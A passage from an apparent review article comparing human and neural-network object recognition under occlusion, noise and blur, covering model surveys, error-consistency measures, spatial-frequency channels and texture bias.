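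The networks chose among a thousand categories, while people made same-different judgements, in which guessing is right half of the time. A person's 87% therefore can't be compared with a network's accuracy, but we can compare which line colours led to the best and worst performance. The older CNNs (VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet) did best with scene-coloured lines and worst with black ones, the opposite of people. Two transformers, ViT and MaxViT, did worst with scene-coloured lines, as people did, although the effects were small. Swin behaved more like the CNNs.

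The networks also differed greatly in how well they withstood the lines. ViT classified 71 of the 80 objects correctly in every condition, while ResNet-101 did so for only 18. In an earlier set of tests, *A deeper look into occlusion types and their impact* (King, Aminoff and Leeds, 2026) found that ConvNeXt, a recent CNN with design features borrowed from transformers, was about as robust as the transformers. Convolution alone therefore can't explain the weakness of the older CNNs.

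The opposite orders may arise because black lines create strong false edges in most photographs, which may disrupt the older CNNs' filters. The same edges may help people by making it obvious that something is in front of the object, whereas a line in the background colour can look like a gap in the object. The experiment did not test this explanation directly.

### Vision-only and vision-language models

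Tousi, Al-Tahan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating model-to-human alignment on image occlusion*, gave people much less time than Kassaw and colleagues did. Twenty-seven participants saw ImageNet photographs for 200 ms, followed by a mask, and chose among 16 everyday categories. Randomly placed circles covered the photographs, leaving 7% to 100% of each image visible. The researchers also tested 24 networks on the same images.

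Some of the models tested were vision-language models, which learn by matching images with written descriptions. They did better than people on the covered images, even when very little was visible. The accuracy of most vision-only models, which learn from images without descriptions, fell steeply. Tousi and colleagues suggest that language helps a model infer the hidden parts of an object.

The results also fit a simpler explanation based on the amount of training data. The vision-only models that declined steeply were trained on fewer images, and one vision-only model trained on more than 100 million images also beat people. Language might still help, but showing this would require models that differ in language and not in the number or variety of their training images.

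Vision-only models often answered "clock" or "bottle" whatever the photograph showed. Tousi and colleagues point out that these objects share visual features with the circular masks, so the networks may have been classifying the masks. Vision-language models tended to make mistakes that people also make, such as confusing dogs with bears or trucks with cars. But even the best two matched people's pattern of confusions only about half as well as people matched one another. People also agreed with one another more than with any network about which categories were hard.

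The brief exposure and the mask probably lowered human accuracy. Several of these models outperformed people who saw each image only briefly, while Swin was slightly less accurate than people who had time to study the images. The two experiments used different images and networks, so they don't show how much of the difference in results came from viewing time.

### Why the percentage hidden is a poor scale

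All of these experiments measure occlusion as a percentage, but not in the same way. Zhu and colleagues measured how much of the object was hidden. Tousi and colleagues placed circles across the whole image, so a circle could cover the object or only the background.

Even a single definition leaves out how the hidden area is arranged. *Naturalistic dataset augmentations lead to more human-like recognition of occluded objects* (Coggan and Tong, 2024) cites a test in which black patches scattered over half of an image cut a CNN's accuracy from about 75% to less than 1%. In IRUO, ResNet-50 was still right 54.0% of the time when black boxes hid more than half of the object. Some of this difference comes from the number of categories, since the scattered-patch test had a thousand and IRUO has 23. But the experiments with small squares and solid boxes used the same categories, and Swin's deficit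 still depended on how the researchers divided the covered area.

A better scale would measure how much useful information remains, which depends on the alternatives. A visible wheel is enough to distinguish a car from an aeroplane's wing, but does little to distinguish it from a bus. The scale of human difficulty that Xu and colleagues propose would reflect this, but using the human accuracies that define the scale as evidence that people are robust would be circular.

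The material of the occluder matters as well. Kassaw and colleagues compared natural occlusion with white, black, noisy and textured boxes and with pasted objects. They concluded that artificial occluders are a reasonable substitute for natural ones when ranking networks, because the rankings were far more alike than chance would produce. But an individual network's rank can still change with the type of occluder. With up to half of the object hidden, the basic transformer ViT ranked eighth of 14 under natural occlusion and last under all five artificial kinds.

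Tests with artificial occluders also don't show how accurate a model will be with natural ones. With more than half of the object hidden, Swin scored 78.9% with black boxes and 59.7% with natural occluders. Part of this gap may come from the images themselves, because the researchers drew the boxes on images where the object had been in full view, while the naturally covered objects were in other, perhaps more crowded, video frames.

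Zhu and colleagues added to AlexNet a memory network that stores the model's responses to uncovered objects and tries to restore the closest stored pattern when part of an object is hidden. This raised accuracy from 40.9% to 46.8% on objects behind plain masks but lowered it from 48.6% to 46.0% on vehicles behind real objects. They suggest that a plain mask mostly silences some of the network's units, while a real object also activates misleading ones. *Exposure to naturalistic occlusion promotes generalized, human-like robustness in deep neural networks* similarly reports that networks trained on artificial occluders remained vulnerable to natural ones.

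### Completing the object or recognising its fragments

People can often name a partly hidden object without perceiving it as whole. *The recognition of partially visible natural objects* (Johnson and Olshausen, 2005) gives the example of a car, which can be identified from a tyre and a bumper. Baker, Erlikhman and colleagues (2018) note that networks, too, could in principle either complete the hidden shape or rely on the visible fragments.

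One of Zhu and colleagues' models detects parts such as wheels and licence plates, and each part counts as a vote for the vehicles in which it would normally appear at that position. The model never fills in missing parts, yet it correctly identified 67.0% of the heavily covered vehicles, more than any of the three CNNs. When the researchers removed information about the parts' relative positions, accuracy fell to 58.9%. High accuracy on covered objects, including that of Swin and the vision-language models, is therefore not evidence that a model fills in missing parts.

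Experiments on completion need to keep the visible fragments the same across conditions. Johnson and Olshausen made two versions of each picture. In one, coloured ovals hid part of an object. In the other, they deleted the same part and moved the ovals behind the object, so the fragments were identical but nothing visible accounted for the gaps. With 60% of the object missing, people felt able to name it in 92% of trials when the ovals were in front and 80% when they were behind.

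In another of their experiments, 40 people judged whether a picture matched a word they had just read. The visible occluder again helped, especially when 60% or 75% of the object was missing, but made no difference when only 15% was missing. The advantage appeared even when a mask followed the picture after only 40 ms, and it did not grow reliably with longer exposure. People evidently use the occluder as well as the fragments. They may be completing the object, or only working out which edges belong to the oval and discounting them, a form of explaining away.

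*Early completion of occluded objects* (Rensink and Enns, 1998) describes a sharper test, in which completing a shape makes it harder to find. A square with a notch cut out of it is easy to find among whole squares. If a disk sits in the notch, the shape looks like a whole square partly behind a disk and becomes hard to find. Someone who relied only on the visible fragment should still find it easily, because the notch has the same outline in both cases. People also complete shapes according to their edges and symmetry even when the result contradicts what they know about the object, as shown in demonstrations by the psychologist Gaetano Kanizsa that are described in *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* (2024).

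A network doesn't search a display as a person does, but researchers can measure how differently it responds to two images. Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, used this approach on displays of squares and disks. Let d₁ be the difference between a network's responses to a square beside a disk and to the same square partly behind it. Let d₂ be the difference between two control displays with an equal change in their flat outlines but no occlusion. The occlusion index is

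(d₂ − d₁) / (d₂ + d₁)

The index was positive for people, because a partly covered square still looks much like a whole one. It was negative at every layer of VGG-16, although it moved towards zero in later layers. AlexNet, GoogLeNet and two ResNets also did not show the human effect.

*What do we see behind an occluder?* found that networks trained to classify objects treated simple occluded shapes similarly to how people do, but not complex ones. The networks may therefore be able to extend a simple contour behind an occluder but not infer a more complicated hidden shape.

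*Amodal Completion of Occluded Objects in Deep Neural Networks*, a 2026 study, tested a visual search model that uses VGG16 for its image features on four tasks that psychologists use to study completion in people. Neither the standard feedforward version nor a fine-tuned version with a recurrent layer completed the covered objects automatically, so adding recurrence is not enough by itself to produce completion, at least in this model. VGG16 is also an old network that does poorly on covered objects, so these tests do not show whether the transformers that nearly match people on IRUO complete hidden shapes or have only become better at recognising fragments.

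## Surveys of many models: accuracy has caught up, errors still differ

Most laboratory comparisons tested only a few networks, and the newer ones often did better. Newer networks usually differ from older ones in design, training task and number of training images, so comparing two networks can't show which difference made one more robust. Testing many models on the same images lets researchers begin to separate these influences.

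### Fifty-two models on 17 sets of images

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) tested 52 models on 17 sets of altered images. Twelve sets came from the 2018 study and include uniform noise, blur, low contrast and rotation. The other five contain sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, photographs rendered in the style of a painting, and "cue conflict" images, which combine the outline of one category with the surface texture of another. None of the sets tests occlusion.

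In the 2018 study, each observer had seen different images, so nobody could check whether people failed on the same ones. Geirhos and colleagues therefore collected new data for those 12 sets, showing the same images to four observers per set. In all, the survey drew on 85,120 trials from 90 people. As before, each image appeared for 200 ms, followed by a mask. The overall scores leave out undamaged images and any condition where human accuracy was below 20%.

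| Model | Design | Training images | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student | CNN | 300 million | 82.9% |
| ViT-L | transformer | 14 million | 73.3% |
| CLIP | transformer, learned from captions | 400 million | 70.8% |
| ResNet-50 (SWSL version) | CNN | 940 million | 67.7% |
| ResNet-50 (standard) | CNN | 1.3 million | 55.9% |
| AlexNet | CNN | 1.3 million | 43.4% |

Noisy Student and this version of ViT-L were more accurate than people on average, Noisy Student by a wide margin. The best models were more accurate than people on 12 of the 17 sets, including uniform noise, but people still did better on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue conflict images and blur. So by 2021 the accuracy gap had closed for noise but not for blur, at least when people saw each image only briefly.

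### Which changes made models more robust?

The amount of training data had the largest effect. ResNet-50 gained about 12 percentage points when it was trained on 940 million images. Its feedforward design stayed the same, so new connections can't explain the gain. The training method did change, though, so the extra data may not explain all of it.

The effect of architecture depended on the amount of data, as averages of the published scores show.

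| Average accuracy | ImageNet only | 14 million images or more |
|---|---|---|
| CNNs | 54.0% (37 models) | 69.7% (9 models) |
| Vision transformers | 64.8% (3 models) | 70.3% (3 models) |

With large training sets, CNNs and transformers were about equally accurate. Among models listed as trained on ImageNet alone, the three transformers were ahead by 11 points. But the smallest, ViT-S, scored 57.9%, slightly below the CNN ResNet-152, so the advantage may be due more to the size of the other two than to their architecture. A regression analysis by Geirhos and colleagues also found a strong effect of data and no overall effect of architecture on accuracy.

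The training objective mattered less than many researchers had hoped. Most of the eight self-supervised models, which learned from photographs without category labels, were no more robust than ordinary CNNs. Three versions of the SimCLR model did much better on noise, low contrast and images stripped of coarse shape, but their training pictures had also been randomly cropped, recoloured and blurred. CNNs trained on labelled pictures with the same alterations were just as robust, so the improvement came from the alterations, not the lack of labels.

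Strong adversarial training lowered accuracy. In this method, an algorithm adds a tiny change to each training image, chosen to mislead the network, and the network learns to give the right answer anyway. Geirhos and colleagues compared five ResNet-50s with increasing amounts of it. Average accuracy was 54.5% without it, 55.1% with the weakest version and 50.1% with the strongest. The adversarially trained networks were more vulnerable to random damage, so learning to resist small, carefully chosen changes evidently didn't protect them from large, random ones. Rotating an image by 90 degrees also lowered their accuracy by 50%.

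### Measuring whether two observers fail on the same images

Two observers can both be right 80% of the time and still fail on different images. To measure this, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann introduced error consistency in *Beyond accuracy* (2020). It starts from the share of images on which two observers are either both right or both wrong, then corrects for the agreement that their accuracies alone would produce. If the observers' accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is

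c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If c_obs is the agreement actually observed, error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Suppose two observers each classify 80 of 100 images correctly. By chance, they would both be right on 64 and both be wrong on 4, so they would agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 76%, they are both right on 68 images and both wrong on 8. Their error consistency is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25. They share twice as many failures as expected by chance, but on 24 images one is right and the other wrong.

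A value of 1 means that two observers fail on exactly the same images, 0 means that they agree no more than expected by chance, and a negative value means that they agree less than expected by chance. The measure depends only on whether each answer is right or wrong, so if a person calls a blurred dog a cat and a network calls it a bottle, that counts as agreement.

Error consistency is also a noisy measure. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) estimated the measure's margin of error by repeatedly resampling the data. It concluded that "the human-machine gap is probably real" but that the measure is too unstable to separate one model from another.

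### Errors in the 2021 survey

In the 2021 survey, more robust models did not always make more human-like errors. CLIP had the highest average error consistency with people, 0.281, and the standard ResNet-50 scored 0.208. Noisy Student, the most accurate model, scored only 0.169. The ResNet-50 with the most adversarial training was about four points less accurate than the one with none, but its error consistency was higher, at 0.240 compared with 0.178.

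Blur was one of the five sets on which people were still more accurate than the models. On these sets, more accurate models also made more human-like errors. There was no such relationship on the other 12 sets, which included noise. Models had become much better at recognising objects in noise, but they did not fail on the same images as people.

Models did, however, tend to fail on the same images as one another. On sketches, error consistency was 0.74 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16, and 0.67 between ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-S. Geirhos and colleagues suspect that models trained on the same photographs learn the same shortcuts, features that predict the label in that collection but may not elsewhere. They tested this by comparing the standard ResNet-50 with one trained on photographs repainted in various styles. On edge drawings, error consistency between these two models was only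 0.10, although they share the same design, compared with 0.68 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16. On silhouettes the difference was small (0.67 compared with 0.71), so the explanation fits some kinds of image better than others.

CLIP, a vision-language model, made more human-like errors than most other models. The amount of training data probably does not explain this on its own, since Noisy Student was trained on a similar number of images. Better labels did not explain it either, because a new ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet, relabelled with CLIP's own answers, showed no real improvement. A ResNet-50 trained with CLIP's method on images and captions did poorly on most of the altered images, so CLIP's results seem to depend on a combination of its design and its training method.

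### New distortions for models trained on web images

A model trained on the web has probably seen many blurry and noisy pictures. Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned web images, and easily found examples of the kinds of damage in Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark. High accuracy on blur might therefore reflect familiarity with blur rather than an ability to cope with damage in general.

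They designed six distortions unlikely to occur on the web, at five strengths each:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the image with another photograph of similar average colour.
- Vertical Lines redraws the image as short coloured strokes.
- Glitched shifts parts of the image sideways and misaligns the colours.
- Luminance Checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares.
- Geometric Shapes covers the image with overlapping figures.
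- Stickers covers it with small patches of other photographs.

The researchers tested 58 vision models and two image-and-text models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also collected 11,400 answers from 19 people in a laboratory. Each person saw two of the six distortions, so the best human score for each distortion comes from a group of about six people. As in the earlier studies, there were 16 categories.

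| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best vision model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |

The best models did much better than the best people on the two distortions that cover the object and on the checkerboard. On the other three, people and models were close, and people beat every model at the strongest level of Vertical Lines. Across all six distortions, GPT-4o averaged 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, both above the average person's 47.0%. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet averaged 19.9%, so standard CNNs still did much worse than people.

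Participants could look at each image for 2.5 seconds, compared with 200 ms followed by a mask in the 2021 study. That is long enough for several eye movements and for signals to travel up and down the visual system many times. The models' lead therefore can't be due to people having too little time for feedback signals to help them.

The results for covered objects need more caution. Depending on the level, the shapes hid an average of 62% to 93% of the object, and the stickers 66% to 92%. Li and colleagues suggest that models compensated by using the visible background, as one might guess "boat" from a strip of water. They did not test which parts of the image the models relied on, so a high score does not show that a model can recognise an object from its visible parts.

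Li and colleagues also suggest that some models cope well with covered objects because they were trained to fill in hidden parts of images. Their data only partly support this. BEiT-v2-L, which was trained this way, scored 43.8% with stickers, better than any person, but only 11.8% with geometric shapes, not far above the 6.25% expected from guessing.

Training on more web data did not guarantee success on the new distortions either. A mid-sized transformer trained on LAION images scored 36.4% overall, while one trained on a 14-million-image version of ImageNet scored 47.1%. The second model also divided images into smaller patches, so the gap may not be due to data alone.

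The researchers fine-tuned a large transformer on more than 336,000 distorted images to check that the images still contained enough information to identify the object. Its accuracy on the strongest Vertical Lines images rose from 19.4% to 90.0%. An image that people find hard to recognize may therefore still contain the information needed to identify the object.

Error consistency between people and models ranged from about 0 to 0.4. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the best models use different strategies from people, but two features of the study weaken that inference. Each image had only one human answer, so the study could not measure how well people agree with one another. In addition, error consistency can reach 1 only if both observers are equally accurate. On Geometric Shapes, the average person scored 34.3% and the best model 81.0%. Even if that model had been right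 on every image the person got right, the two would have been both right or both wrong on only 53.3% of images, and their error consistency would have been about 0.22.

### Errors at the same level of human difficulty

Xu and colleagues addressed both problems by reanalysing the 2021 data, in which several people saw every image. They grouped the conditions by how hard people found them, left out those in which people were guessing, and divided each model's agreement with people by people's agreement with one another. They measured both error consistency and how often two observers gave the same wrong answer.

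When images were moderately hard, people tended to fail on the same ones and often gave the same wrong answers. Some damaged images seem to lead many people to a particular wrong category. As images got harder, errors differed more from person to person.

Vision-language models such as CLIP agreed with people most consistently. On moderately hard images, CNNs agreed with people more than vision transformers did, even though the transformers were often more accurate. On very hard images, the transformers agreed with people more. With strong blur or uniform noise, the CNNs' error consistency with people fell almost to zero. One possible explanation is that texture and shape usually indicate the same category when damage is mild, so a CNN that relies on texture and a person who relies on shape often make the same mistakes. Once the damage destroys the texture, the CNN loses the cue it relies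 on, while the person can still use shape.

No model came close to the level of agreement between people. The differences between model families are harder to interpret because the families also differ in their training data. The transformer group also included EfficientNet, which is a convolutional network.

### The pattern of confusions

Error consistency depends only on whether each answer was right. A confusion matrix also shows which wrong answers were given, because it lists how often each category gets each answer. In *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) used these tables to look for pairs of categories that are confused more often in one direction than the other. If 10% of cat pictures get the answer "dog" but only 4% of dog pictures get "cat", the asymmetry for that pair is 0.06.

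In an analysis of data from the 2018 study, confusions showed some asymmetry in 71% of category pairs for people and about 45% for standard CNNs. These asymmetries averaged 0.042 for people and between 0.12 and 0.15 for the CNNs. The networks' fewer but much stronger asymmetries extend the earlier finding that their answers collapse onto categories such as "bottle". The collapse usually involved several categories.

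Newer models showed the same difference from people. CLIP and five other models that rank among the most human-like on error consistency had asymmetries in about 50% of pairs, compared with 92% for people in the same analysis. Networks trained on noise had weak asymmetries, as people do, but in fewer pairs than people did.

Caglar and colleagues think that people's widespread, slight asymmetries reflect a graded sense of how similar categories are. Random mistakes could produce some of the same pattern. The researchers counted a pair as asymmetric if the two rates differed at all, so a few slips of attention or of the mouse would give people more asymmetric pairs. The size of the asymmetries is better evidence, because every observer's were weaker than the standard CNNs'.

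Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry*, analysed confusions with rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of how much information a message can lose before errors become too costly. They treat an observer as a channel that receives the true category *X* and puts out an answer *Y*. From the confusion matrix, they infer a cost for each mistake, on the assumption that an observer makes cheap mistakes more often than costly ones. They then calculate

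R(D) = the smallest I(X; Y) for which the average cost is at most D

Here I(X; Y) is the information, in bits, that the answers carry about the true categories. With 16 equally common categories, perfect answers carry 4 bits and random guesses carry none. The curve of R against D shows how much information the observer needs to keep the distortion from its errors, D, below a given level. A steep curve means that each reduction in D requires a lot more information. High curvature means that this trade-off changes abruptly along the curve.

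In a comparison of people with 18 networks, most networks had steeper, more abrupt curves than people did, even after adjusting for accuracy. CLIP was about as accurate as people, but its curve was steeper and more abrupt. The curvature for vision transformers, however, did not differ reliably from people's.

They describe human vision as close to the best possible trade-off. The analysis can't test this because it assumes that every observer uses information optimally given the inferred costs. It does show that observers with the same accuracy can distribute their errors differently, but a difference in the shape of these curves does not identify the mechanism behind it.

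### Current multimodal models

The newest multimodal models have mostly been compared with people on other visual tasks, and the results vary widely. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) tested grouping, the ability to see separate elements as belonging together. People were right 71.9% of the time, GPT-5.1 81.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 83.8%. Higher accuracy again did not go with more human-like answers. On a measure of agreement with people, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.372, while the less accurate Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.482, close to the 0.489 that people themselves scored.

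Other tasks remain very hard for these models. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which includes counting connected regions in a picture, three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% of the problems and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. *GestaltBench* (2026) tested whether 11 vision-language models could recognise things that emerge only when a viewer combines local cues. They averaged 18.7%, although they recognised 74% to 81% of ordinary reference images. Models have therefore closed the accuracy gap in naming the main object in a damaged picture, but not in vision generally.

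*Human-Like Attention?* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2026) compared multimodal models with 1,250 people on visual search, where the task is to find a target among distractors. Model and human error rates had a correlation of 0.82 across conditions, but people and models can reach their answers differently even when their error rates match this closely. When the target was absent, people took longer to make sure, while in complex displays the models became heavily biased towards answering either "present" or "absent".

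### Does the closed gap say anything about the brain?

These surveys can be read as evidence that robust recognition needs no special biological mechanism. ResNet-50 became much more robust with more data and no new connections, and on LAION-C, models that process an image in a single pass matched or beat people who had 2.5 seconds to look. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 50 people and more than 1,000 models on objects broken into fragments of outline. People did well even with few fragments. Most models barely beat chance, but those trained on about 5 billion images began to approach human accuracy. Like people, these models recognised objects better when the fragments followed the direction of the outline. Joining fragments into a contour is often thought to need dedicated circuits in the brain, but the paper suggests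 that a system may be able to learn it from enough images.

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, argue instead that the best models succeed in ways that have little to do with biological vision. Some of their evidence comes from recordings of monkeys' IT cortex. More accurate networks used to predict the activity of these neurons better, but the trend reversed once networks passed about 70% accuracy on ImageNet. EVA-02, a close relative of the models that did best on LAION-C, predicted IT activity no better than MobileNetV3, a 2019 network. Other evidence comes from an online game in which people marked the parts of a photograph that they considered important for recognising the object. The researchers compared these maps with the pixels that most affected each network's answer. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 matched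 people best, and more accurate models matched them less well, often because they relied on backgrounds or even watermarks.

This is substantial evidence that the most accurate models are not the best models of the brain. It is less direct evidence about robustness, because the comparisons did not focus on noise, blur or occlusion. The maps are also limited, because people may mark different parts of an image from those their visual system used.

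The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different questions. The accuracy results show that, given enough data, a model can match human accuracy on these tests without recurrence, but not how people reach that accuracy. A brain might use feedback to do with modest experience what a feedforward network does with hundreds of millions of images, a practical benefit that van Bergen and Kriegeskorte propose. The evidence on strategies shows that many successful models work differently from people, but it doesn't show that a lack of recurrence explains the difference.

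Linsley and colleagues developed a method that rewards a network, during training on ImageNet, for relying on the same parts of each image that people marked as important. Networks trained this way predicted IT activity better and classified objects more like people do. The method works on existing designs, including feedforward vision transformers, so at least some of the difference in strategy between networks and people comes from what networks learn, not from the connections they lack.

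## How noise, blur and occlusion disrupt a convolutional network

Any greyscale image is a sum of waves of brightness, from long waves that carry coarse shape to short ones that carry fine detail. A wave that repeats every 10 pixels has a spatial frequency of 0.1 cycles per pixel, and longer waves have lower frequencies. We can calculate what noise and blur do to each wave with simple mathematics, but to predict how they affect a CNN, we also need experiments that show which waves the network relies on.

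### What noise and blur do to fine detail

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) found that the very small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset had most of their energy at low spatial frequencies, while independent Gaussian noise had equal energy at every frequency.

In typical photographs, the strength of the waves is roughly proportional to 1/f, where *f* is the frequency. If a photograph and the noise are equally strong at 0.02 cycles per pixel, the photograph's waves are only a fifth as strong as the noise at 0.1 cycles per pixel. Doubling the noise moves the point of equality down to 0.01, so increasing noise obscures fine detail before it obscures coarse shape.

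Gaussian blur multiplies the strength of each wave by

exp(−2π²σ²f²)

where σ is the width of the blur in pixels. The table applies this formula to a 4-pixel blur and the 1/f rule to the noise example.

| Spatial frequency (cycles per pixel) | Signal left after blur | Photograph's strength relative to noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 88% | 1 |
| 0.05 | 45% | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | less than 0.001% | 0.1 |

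The multiplier never reaches zero, so in principle a program given σ could undo the blur by dividing each wave by its multiplier. But digital images store brightness as whole numbers, usually from 0 to 255. At 0.2 cycles per pixel, the blur shrinks even a strong wave to far less than 1, and rounding erases it.

### Averaging, and why standard CNNs do not learn it

Averaging *n* neighbouring pixels divides the standard deviation of independent noise by √n, so averaging a 5 × 5 patch cuts a standard deviation of 100 to 20. It hardly changes the brightness of an object much wider than five pixels. An object 100 units brighter than its background therefore differs from it by one standard deviation of the noise before averaging and by about five afterwards.

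Correlated errors do not cancel in this way. If *s* is the noise's standard deviation and ρ is the average correlation between pixels in the patch, the standard deviation of the average is

s · √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

If the noise has a correlation of ρ = 0.8 between every pair of pixels in a 5 × 5 patch, averaging over the patch lowers the noise's standard deviation only from 100 to 90. Averaging over larger patches doesn't solve the problem, because the correlated noise that Jang and colleagues used follows the same 1/f pattern as photographs. It is therefore about as strong relative to the object at low frequencies as at high ones.

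A CNN can average pixels with a 5 × 5 filter whose weights are all 1/25. Yin and colleagues tested a similar operation by training a CIFAR-10 network with a fixed filter at its input that removed high frequencies. It was more accurate than an ordinary network on images with noise or blur, but less accurate on images with fog or low contrast, which mostly affect low frequencies.

Standard CNNs apparently don't learn to average because they are trained on clear photographs, where averaging discards fine detail without any benefit. To find out how useful that detail is, Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on ImageNet pictures containing only the highest frequencies. People could see almost nothing in these pictures, yet the networks assigned about half of them to the correct one of a thousand categories. Networks given only coarse blobs of colour were right more than 30% of the time.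 Both kinds of information help, so a network that discards fine detail should lose accuracy on clean images. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) reports this loss for training methods that reduce a network's reliance on high frequencies.

More recent measurements of individual network units support this explanation. In *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, Jang and Tong showed striped patterns to eight standard CNNs and recorded which stripe widths produced the strongest responses. Units in these networks responded most strongly to much finer stripes than did units in the same eight designs trained partly on blurred photographs. This bias toward fine detail therefore depends on the training images and is not built into the architecture.

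Frequency doesn't explain every kind of damage. Yin and colleagues trained a network on images with added noise whose average energy at each frequency matched that of fog. On the heaviest real fog, the network's accuracy was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for an ordinary network. Energy at each frequency doesn't capture how the waves line up with one another and with the scene, which evidently also matters.

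### The frequencies that people and networks use

In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) compared 14 people with 76 networks using critical band masking. They added noise to low-contrast greyscale photographs in one frequency band at a time. Each of the seven bands was an octave wide, so its highest frequency was twice its lowest. If noise in a band makes objects hard to recognise, the observer must rely on that band. For each band, the researchers found the noise strength that reduced accuracy to 50%. They then fitted a bell curve to the results, which they call the observer's channel.

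People's channel was one octave wide, about the same as for recognising letters, and noise between roughly 28 and 56 cycles per image disrupted their recognition most. The networks' channels were 2.3 to 6 octaves wide, so noise too coarse or too fine to affect people still disrupted the networks.

The channel may look narrower in people than in networks partly because people tolerate more noise. The strongest noise had a standard deviation of 0.16, and the analysis assigned zero sensitivity to any band in which an observer could withstand it. An observer who tolerates more noise overall will have more of these bands and appear to have a narrower channel, even if the relative importance of the bands is the same.

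These results also show that people do not simply rely on low frequencies. In an image 224 pixels wide, 28 cycles per image is 0.125 cycles per pixel, and a 4-pixel blur leaves less than 1% of the signal at that frequency. People can still recognise objects under substantial blur, so they can probably use lower frequencies when the middle ones disappear. The masking experiment couldn't show this because its noise left the other bands intact.

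Feedforward networks do not always have wide channels. *VFA* (Darvishi-Bayazi, Arefin and colleagues, 2024) ran the same test on more than 1,200 models and found that larger models and those trained on more data tended to have narrower channels. One version of the transformer BEiT-v2 matched the human curve. Models with narrower channels also tended to be more accurate on the 17 sets of altered images from the 2021 survey, but channel width accounted for only about 16% of the variation in accuracy (a correlation of −0.4).

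A narrow channel may not itself make a network robust. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) examined CNNs that earlier researchers had trained both to classify images and to match activity in the human ventral stream. The more these networks relied on the human frequency band, the better they resisted adversarial attacks, which are tiny image changes chosen to mislead them (correlation 0.98). But when the researchers used altered training images to steer other networks towards the same band, resistance did not improve and sometimes fell. Steering networks towards low frequencies helped only a little. Shao and colleagues conclude that the shift in frequencies is probably a by-product of learning more human-like features. They did not test random noise, so a narrower channel might still help with ordinary image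 damage.

### Texture, local shape and outline

Frequency describes the scale of the detail a network uses but not what the detail represents, which may be surface texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 pictures in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's matched the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

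The researchers think CNNs rely on texture because texture alone is nearly enough to classify ImageNet images. Their evidence includes BagNets, networks that classify an image from small patches without using the patches' arrangement. With patches of 9 × 9 pixels, a BagNet's top five guesses included the right category 70.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

A reliance on texture could explain why networks fail under both noise and blur, since noise adds a fine texture of its own and blur removes the object's. To test the link, Geirhos and colleagues repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless for telling categories apart. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose shape over texture 81% of the time. It also handled almost every distortion, including uniform noise, better than the standard version, but it handled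 blur worse. Relying on shape evidently differs from relying on low frequencies, since sharp outlines also contain high frequencies, which blur weakens.

Later studies have cast doubt on how strongly standard CNNs prefer texture. In the original pictures, the texture covers the whole image, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the texture from the background substantially raised the shape scores of 86 networks.

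Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that the score is only a ratio. A network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. They also found that people often disagreed about which texture a picture contained. Agreement was 0.29 for texture and 0.73 for shape, where 1 is perfect agreement. People may therefore have chosen the shape partly because they could not identify the texture. Subramanian and colleagues used the same pictures, so these problems also weaken their finding that networks with narrower channels have a stronger shape bias.

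In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time instead of putting two kinds in conflict. They smoothed away texture while keeping edges, or cut pictures into square tiles and shuffled them. Shuffling large tiles breaks up an object's overall shape but keeps its small parts intact, while shuffling small tiles breaks up the parts too.

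| Share of original accuracy kept | Standard ResNet-50 |
|---|---|
| Texture smoothed | 80% |
| Shuffled in a 3 × 3 grid | 83% |
| Shuffled in a 6 × 6 grid | 28% |

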